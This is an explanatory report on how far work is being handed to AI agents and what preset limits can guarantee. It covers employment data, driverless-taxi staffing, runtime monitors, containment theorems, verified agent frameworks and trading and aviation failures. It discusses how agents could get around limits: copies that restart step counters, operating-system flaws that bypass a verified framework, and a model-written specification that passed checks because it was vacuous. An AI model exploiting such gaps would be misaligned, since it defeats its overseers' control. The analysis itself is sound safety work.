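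Delegation has not risen steadily as the models have improved. Anthropic (2026) found slightly more collaborative use in one week of February 2026 than in the previous November, both in the app and in business software. This is some evidence against a simple drift towards full automation, but the period is short, and an increase in casual users could also explain the change.

The categories are also blurred. In an Anthropic example quoted by HR Dive, someone asks for a complete memo, which counts as automation, and then edits it alone, which Anthropic cannot see. The reverse can happen if someone discusses a plan with Claude and then uses the result without reading it. The share of conversations also doesn't measure the share of working time, because a ten-second question counts as much as an afternoon's project.

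Records of coding agents give a better idea of how long AI works unattended. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code, its coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, ending in January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed, which works only as long as they notice problems in time.

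Much longer runs are now possible. Hinchcliffe reports that a system of about 1,000 agents took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Few tasks are so well suited to running without people, because any mistake in the proof makes the check fail. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that coding agents at OpenAI now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. That figure measures how much work the agents do, but not whether they could continue without the staff.

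Workers would like to hand over many of their tasks to AI. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The workers favoured having an AI agent automate 46% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 45% of the occupations, however, the most common preference was an equal partnership between person and AI. People can want some of their tasks automated and still want to keep their jobs. But employers make most of these decisions, and they may have no more valuable work to give their workers.

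### Employment

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment records should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that there was no widespread displacement in the United States. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada reported in November that it had found no broad evidence that AI was substantially reducing hiring. Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, but this included jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other common cause.

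Employers report a larger effect. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. By comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The companies' explanations are also hard to check. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made them unnecessary, while another may replace staff with AI without saying so.

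A large fall in young workers' employment can barely change total employment. Suppose the most exposed occupations provide a fifth of all jobs and people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of those jobs. If employment for that group in those occupations falls by 19%, the economy loses about 0.3% of its jobs, which an ordinary year's growth could hide.

Companies can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If ten people leave a firm of 100 each year and it replaces only five, its hiring halves but its headcount falls by just 5% in the first year. People looking for a first job notice at once, while current employees may not notice for years. The pattern in France fits the start of such a process, but it would also fit a temporary slump in hiring.

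Another reason impressive test results have not yet changed employment much is that a job usually contains some tasks AI does well and others it does badly. Employers still need someone for the latter, as the economics of bottlenecks would predict. Anthropic (2026) tries to account for this by measuring how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting each task by its importance and by how often Claude succeeds at it. By this measure, data entry keyers and database architects are highly exposed, but many other occupations are not.

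Many people also have no use for the newest abilities. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the model's gain on the Remote Labor Index shows that it can do tasks that were previously impossible, but says it is not much better than a cheaper model for most purposes. Adoption is less of an obstacle than it was with earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population used generative AI within three years, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. But people can use AI for tasks such as writing emails without their jobs being automated.

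Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied the Remote Labor Index, allows a direct comparison between AI's ability and demand for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. Projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours, but this does little for freelancers whose speciality is no longer in demand. So far, clients who could give some of their projects to an agent are still hiring people, though often for different work.

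### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Driverless taxis can look fully automated to a passenger but still depend on people elsewhere. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. When a car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. The worker does not steer, and the car can reject the advice.

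In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 294 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. If each car spent 100 hours a week on the road, the fleet would need 7,500 full-time human drivers. On these assumptions, Waymo has removed about 96% of the driving jobs and replaced the other 4% with remote work. The calculation leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or attend crashes, although taxi drivers used to do some of that work themselves.

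The ratio can improve quickly. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, a Waymo rival that General Motors later closed, employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, and that they had to assist a car every 2.5 to five miles. This count isn't directly comparable with Waymo's because it covers more kinds of staff, but a service with more workers than cars had automated very little. A good test of whether a service runs without people is how many it employs per unit of work, and whether that number is falling.

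The few people who remain can still be necessary. One assistant can look after 43 cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that replies were delayed and cars stood still in traffic. Seventy assistants are more than enough if 1% of 3,000 cars need help at a given moment, but too few if 10% do, because 300 cars are then waiting for help. The company could hire more staff or let the cars make more decisions themselves. The second option is cheaper, but it removes an approval step in unusual conditions.

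### What experts expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them in late 2023 and produced very different forecasts for two events that sound alike. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

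The date for automating every occupation should not be later than the date for automating every task, let alone 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both groups were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The researchers may have thought that an occupation includes responsibilities and relationships that a list of tasks leaves out. The group that forecast occupations also considered particular ones first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles.

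People can cite the same survey to argue that full automation is near, using its 2047 date, or remote, using its 2116 date. The dates are also unstable, since a similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. Progress since 2023 has been faster than many researchers expected, so a new survey would probably give earlier dates, but its researchers would need to explain the gap between the two dates before either could guide a decision.

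Newer panels have asked about nearer events that are easier to measure than the automation of all human labour. In the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. A person would still be working during those hours, so the forecast doesn't measure how much work will run without people.

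Whether people will keep control of AI is a separate question from what AI can do. For *The Future of Human Agency*, a joint project of the Pew Research Center and Elon University, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked 540 experts whether by 2035 designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of these experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They were not a random sample, so their reasons are more informative than the percentages, which cannot represent expert opinion in general. Many of those who said no thought that companies would profit from keeping control and that people would give it up for convenience. Both are predictions about what people will choose, and they don't show whether people could choose otherwise.

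Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months. At that rate it would pass 100% around March 2027, which is impossible, so the growth has to slow down even if AI continues to improve. The trend also depends on companies continuing to spend money on better models and on governments allowing it, so it cannot show what would happen if they made different decisions.

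Forecasts have a similar limitation. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the forecasts exclude a worldwide halt to AI research, one of the main ways people might prevent full automation. Even if every respondent had been certain of 2047, the survey would not establish strong inevitability, the claim that full automation would happen even if people tried to stop it.

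## Theory of preset limits: what can be guaranteed before a process runs

Experienced users often let coding agents work without approving each step, so their control depends partly on limits they set before the run. These limits do not require anyone to react quickly, so they are an obvious response to Wiener's worry that people would understand a fast machine too late. Computer scientists know a good deal about which limits will hold because they had to restrain downloaded programs and untrustworthy users long before AI agents existed.

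### What a monitor can enforce

Many preset limits work through a *monitor*, a program that checks each step another program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break a rule. A firewall is a monitor, and so is the part of an operating system that blocks programs from opening files without permission. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that this kind of monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that a specified bad event must never happen.

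More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite step, after which nothing can put it right. Let σ be a run, σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps, and Γ the set of runs that obey the rule. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by any continuation at all is also outside Γ.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. The first message sent after a read breaks the rule permanently. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program before it sends a message.

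Monitors can enforce only such rules because they can detect what a program has done but not what it will do next. A monitor cannot, for example, enforce the rule that every customer who pays eventually gets served. However long a customer has waited, service may still come at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the seller has broken the rule. It can forbid the seller to do anything else between taking the money and delivering, but a seller who stops work still complies with that restriction. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness property*, and a mechanism that can only block actions cannot guarantee it.

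A monitor cannot enforce every deadline. "No customer waits more than an hour" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of minutes, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can prevent the step that would break it.

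Rules about secrets are also hard to enforce because a single run does not show whether a message gives a secret away. That depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Monitors that protect secrets therefore have to enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program reads the file containing the secret, and this stops many harmless messages.

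Safety properties are easy to combine. If one monitor enforces a budget and another enforces a list of sellers, running both enforces both limits. But each monitor has to observe every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with it. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

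### Why no test works for every program

It would be better to know before running a program whether it would ever do harm. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer even a much simpler question, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. This result is known as *Rice's theorem*.

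*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result on the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. Suppose a test could always determine whether a program will do harm. Take any program *T* and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so the harm test would reveal whether *T* halts. Turing proved that no test can do this for every *T*, so no perfect test for harm exists.

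Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Guaranteeing its safety would then mean guaranteeing the safety of every program, and they conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

The conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which the control must stop every harmful run and allow all others. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate test could have a very small error rate, though never zero. But those errors could all be refusals of harmless programs. A test that approves only programs it can prove harmless will never approve a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm is right. The theorem therefore allows for safe tests, but any such test must sometimes refuse a harmless program.

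*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers need to know about particular programs, not all programs. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints one sentence and stops. Engineers could also design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

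Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers have verified restricted programs for uses like train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot work under the same restrictions. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary either, and that a capable system would choose routines likely to finish and to help.

CSER is right that solving hard problems does not require the ability to run every possible program. However, many of today's agents write and run code, so they fit fairly well the assumption CSER wants engineers to avoid, that a system can run any program. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem proves that they must be. The theorem is no reason to give up on preset limits, but CSER's reply offers little reassurance to a firm that lets an agent run whatever code it writes.

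### Programs built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from parts that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They care most about halting. An ordinary neural network already halts, because it turns an input into an output with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations.

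If the input is *L* bits long, there are only 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle somebody could check the output for each one. In practice, there are far too many to check, since even an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking outputs as they appear. A *judge* program examines each one and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system has then passed the judge, though they admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

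The guarantee does not hold for agents because they work in loops. Each output becomes part of the next input, and the process may never end. Melo and colleagues propose counting the steps of the whole loop and forcing it into a final state when it reaches a set limit. The construction that Alfonseca and colleagues used then no longer works, because if *T* may take at most a million steps, a tester can find out whether it finishes by running it for a million steps.

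Forcing a system to halt makes it possible in principle to determine whether it is harmful, but the computation may take too long, or may show that the system is harmful. A time limit also restricts an agent's computation more than its effects on the world. The agent can do damage in its first second, and stopping it does not cancel orders it has already sent. If it can start copies of itself, each with a fresh counter, limiting each run does not limit the total running time.

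### A purchasing agent with a $500 cap

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent buy supplies and, to limit its losses, caps each order at $500. The monitor that enforces the cap never fails. If the firm runs five copies of the agent and each places 200 orders a day, together they can spend $500,000 a day (5 × 200 × $500) without breaking the limit. If a software update let each copy place 2,000 orders a day, they could spend $5 million, because the cap limits only the size of each order and not the number of orders.

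The firm could add further limits one at a time:

| Limits in force | Most the agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|
| $500 an order | No maximum |
| Also at most five copies | No maximum |
| Also at most 200 orders a day per copy | $500,000 |
| Also a total budget of $20,000 a day | $20,000 |
| Also a list of permitted sellers | $20,000, all of it to listed sellers |

Limiting the number of copies does not limit spending by itself, because each copy can order faster. The total budget provides most of the protection, and with it in place the firm hardly needs the limits on copies and orders. A daily budget of $20,000 still allows $7.3 million a year, so the firm may want an annual budget too. The list of sellers doesn't change how much the agents can spend, but a fraudster who deceives an agent gets no money without also getting onto the list or taking over a listed seller's account.

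All five copies also have to share one count of the remaining budget. If $500 remains and all five check the count at the same moment, each can place a $500 order, and together they spend $2,500. To prevent this, the monitor has to set aside the money for one order before it considers the next.

The firm has now bounded its spending, but not the harm an agent could cause. An agent could comply with every limit in the table and still buy a $40 seal of the wrong grade for a pump, causing a leak that could close the plant for a week. It could also accept a $300 order whose contract renews automatically or carries a large penalty, or describe an unannounced product to a supplier in the notes to an order.

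The agents could also fail to buy something the firm badly needs. No cap or list will make them order it, because eventually ordering it is a liveness property. "Spare parts arrive within five days" is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop the five days from passing. The budget makes this problem slightly worse, since agents that waste the day's $20,000 by noon cannot buy an urgent part in the afternoon.

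The firm can prevent some of these harms with a list of approved parts and a standard contract, but only the ones somebody has thought of. In general, it is easier to limit actions than consequences. The monitor can check an order and stop it before it goes out. Any damage happens later, when the monitor can no longer act, and depends on the seal, the pump and the installers. To enforce a rule that no order may cause more than $20,000 of damage, the monitor would have to predict each order's consequences.

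### Proofs that hold whatever the AI does

Researchers can now prove a good deal about limits on actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) analyses the *framework*, the ordinary software that receives an AI system's requests and carries them out. The paper treats the AI as a black box that may request any action the framework recognises, in any order, and proves that the framework will carry out only the permitted ones.

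They did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. The verified version lets an agent read files only inside one folder, call only the tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps. Since the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, it holds however capable the AI is and whatever it is trying to do. This is a good answer to the worry that a limit fitted to one system will fail with a more capable successor.

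The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the framework. A flaw in the operating system could give it another route, and Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They recommend isolating the whole process as a second defence. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding such flaws, so the proof's central assumption becomes less likely to hold as AI improves, even though the proof itself stays valid.

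The list of recognised actions also has to be short and specific. If one of them is "run any command", the proof shows only that the agent runs commands. Even with a short list, the method does not cover lies or manipulation, because the framework checks the type of a message but not whether it is true. In the purchasing example, it could enforce the budget and the list of sellers, but it could not guarantee that the agent describes the firm's needs honestly.

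Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs, and one of their tests shows how a correct proof can be worthless. The specification template had no field for what the program did, and a model that could see the program's code left the nearest field empty. The rule that every entry in that field must be permitted was then true, because there were no entries. The specification passed all three quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. They conclude that the process needs another check to catch rules that are true only because they apply to nothing.

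### Guaranteed safe AI

Limits on consequences require predicting what an action will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of methods that combine such predictions with proof. Each method has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. For the purchasing agent, the world model would have to cover what each grade of seal does in each pump. The specification might require that an order have less than a one-in-a-million chance of closing the plant, and the verifier would reject any order without a proof of this.

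Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems should have to provide such evidence, as makers of other safety-critical equipment do. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues that AI systems should be allowed to act on their own only with guarantees that limit what they can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate and publish figures such as the average time between failures.

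This definition is useful because it shows where the uncertainty in a proof has gone. For any harm named in the specification,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions are false).

A proof can reduce the first term to zero, but it doesn't change the second. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the firm can be only 99% sure of avoiding the harm, even with a flawless proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same qualification when it describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

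Testing alone gives a weaker guarantee than people often think. A system with a 0.3% chance of failing each day has about a 5% chance of running for 1,000 days without a failure, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. A failure-free record of that length is therefore not enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a system that fails about once a year. The calculation also assumes that future days will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if someone is looking for a weakness. A proof, by contrast, covers cases that nobody has tested, provided they fall within the model.

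### Does the model match the world?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone who doubted that an AI system was safe now has to be convinced that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers work directly on what could go wrong and how to prevent it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, treats this talk as one of the two most substantial criticisms. The other is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to construct such proofs.

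A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that physicists do have a complete account of the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. The second point is stronger. Nobody can use the laws that govern a pump's particles to predict when its seal will leak, because nobody can measure all the particles or do the calculation. But engineers can choose a pump with few parts and well-understood behaviour, just as programmers can avoid code that is hard to verify. This approach works for equipment but is much less promising for customers, rivals or patients, because nobody can redesign them to suit a proof.

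Manufacturers sell drones without proving that they can't crash, and DNA synthesis machines without proving that nobody can use them to make smallpox. Such proofs would be very valuable, so their absence suggests that they are very hard to produce. AI may make proofs easier to produce, but it would also have to supply accurate models of the systems involved.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI systems learn simplified models of their surroundings and the error of the simplification can be measured. Risk calculations can then account for this error instead of treating the model as perfect. However, the error is measured under conditions the system has already met, and people most want guarantees for new conditions.

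Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that somebody still has to show that the model fits the world. But moving the problem from the AI system to the model can be worthwhile, because the firm's engineers can inspect a written model of a pump and test it against real pumps, whereas they cannot inspect an AI system's reasons for choosing a seal in the same way.

### What the programme has achieved

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The first plan was to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

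ARIA has since changed course. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but now thought that most of the abilities the programme needed would soon be available anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new director, Ammann, writes that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and in 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

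Ammann and Dalrymple's main evidence for the approach comes from HACMS, an older American military programme. Its engineers used formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, in real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew. The components withstood prolonged attacks by people hired to break in. This is a strong result, but the components, like a firewall, are ordinary software with a precise specification. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications will do more to secure the software around AI than to predict AI's effects.

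Proofs of this kind may become much easier to produce. Ammann notes that the effort they took in the past grew out of proportion to the size of the system, but she thinks AI tools could change that. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The hard part would then be getting the specification and the assumptions right. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on these, and she wants better ways for people to audit them. For example, a checker can confirm that agents never exceed a limit of $20,000 a day, but somebody at the firm has to decide whether that is the right limit.

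### What tight limits cost

A monitor that can't predict consequences has to refuse some harmless actions to be sure of stopping the harmful ones. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one, and that in the extreme case the rule permits nothing. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the same extreme for superintelligence. People could seal it in a cage that blocks all signals, but they would then get no use from it. They also mention the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's milder proposal to let an AI system answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to pick a part from a catalogue but not to write a contract.

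*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It shows that a safe and trusted system can't always match human ability, because there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system can't. The proof resembles those of Gödel and Turing. The paper acknowledges that its definitions are very strict. The proof also doesn't show that such problems are common in practice, so a firm might never encounter one.

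Ordinary limits have a more noticeable drawback. Suppose the firm needs more than $20,000 of supplies on one day in 20. On those days, the agents must wait for a person to approve further spending. Raising the budget to $100,000 would avoid most of the waiting, but the firm could then lose five times as much on any day. If the firm keeps the lower budget and has a person approve spending above it, it again depends on a reviewer who is available and pays attention.

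The firm could go further and fix the part, quantity, price and seller of every order in advance. The agent could then do very little harm, but an ordinary program could place the same orders. The firm wants an AI agent for the decisions it has not already made, such as finding a substitute when a manufacturer discontinues a part. Preset limits can restrict the substitute's price and seller, but they can't ensure that it will work. And if people at the firm need to see some options before they know what they want, like the customer choosing a café design, they can't write a complete specification before the run.

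## Case reports: preset limits in trading, aircraft and weapons

Stockbrokers, aircraft makers and armed forces have run machines under preset limits for decades, often at speeds that leave people little time to step in. When such a machine fails badly, official investigators usually work out which limits it had and why those limits did not help. Most of these machines follow fixed programs and have far less discretion than an AI agent. But their designers, like the firm with the purchasing agent, had to decide beforehand which quantity to limit.

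### The market access rule

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*. According to *Market Access*, a page by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the rule effectively ended unchecked access by requiring brokers to apply their controls before a trade.

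The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires two kinds of financial check. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

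As with the purchasing agents' daily budget, a customer cannot get around a preset total by splitting a large order into small ones. However, the rule lets the broker choose the threshold and requires only that it be "appropriate".

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

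In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

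Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, buying about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and selling short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

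The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would not have stopped them. Knight did cap the price of each order, but the cap did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The danger came from the combined size of the trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight added an average of about $148 million to its positions every minute, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the run in about a second.

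Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. The screen did not display the limits or give alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Like Wiener's driver, they had a way to stop but too little information to use it in time.

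The market access rule had been in force for a year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, mainly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on leftover test data, and had responded by fixing that particular fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

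Knight's failure is therefore strong evidence against limits that exist only on paper, but only weak evidence against preset limits in general. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of recent inspection findings, shows that such gaps persist. Some firms set thresholds too high for their business, exempted certain types of order, or ran separate control systems without adding up a customer's activity across them. The list does not show how common these faults are.

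### When the limits disrupted the market

Price bands limit trading in a given share across the whole market, whereas the market access rule limits each broker. On 6 May 2010 many American share prices collapsed and then recovered within a very short time. Regulators and exchanges responded with a system of price bands, which started in April 2013 (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019). *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, explains that for most of the day a large company's shares could trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that listed the share halted trading for at least five minutes.

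On 24 August 2015, after steep falls overseas, a large number of sell orders arrived when the market opened. The bands halted trading 1,278 times, compared with 39 times on a typical day. More than 1,000 of the halts were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares and track the value of a basket of other assets. With many of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, so they offered to buy less. Prices then swung further and set off more halts. Trading stopped at least five times in each of 79 securities.

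The bands also slowed the recovery by halting the price corrections they were supposed to allow. They were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of the day, so a fund could fall from $100 to $90 without a halt. After 9:45 the normal width applied, and a quick rise from $90 would hit the upper edge at $94.50. More than 60% of the day's halts came when prices were rising, and most of those were after 9:45.

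The checks required by the market access rule made matters worse. Some market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, wanted to buy more but had reached their preset risk limits, and someone had to override the limits by hand. Other firms' trading systems probably shut down because their fail-safes treated the extreme prices as data errors. Each limit made sense for the firm that set it, but together they removed buyers when they were most needed.

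A limit on the whole market failed to trigger. Exchanges were supposed to stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies fell by 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, reports that the largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%, while the official index fell by 5.2%. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. A market-wide halt might not have helped, since some market makers said they had held back from trading because they feared one.

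The exchange had an interest in how its report explained the day, because some of the proposals would send more orders to exchanges like it. But the SEC's figures for the halts nearly match the exchange's. The SEC also found that 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, so the trouble, though severe, was concentrated in a minority of them.

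Regulators kept the price bands but had to correct them, even though a price is easy to measure. Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) describes a change under which trading resumes after a halt only when the listing exchange has found a new price, unless a technical fault prevents it, and never without a band in place. In 2019 the SEC made the system permanent and stopped doubling the bands' width at the opening. It cited research that found less extreme temporary volatility than under the previous system, though the result depended on the method. In June 2026 the exchanges proposed temporary bands for overnight trading, in SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

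### Airbus protections and Air France 447

In most modern airliners, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus uses this arrangement, called fly-by-wire, to limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do. In the standard mode, *normal law*, the computers stop the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15 degrees, and they limit bank, the sideways tilt, to 67 degrees. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists three further protections, against excessive speed, excessive load on the structure, and too high an *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

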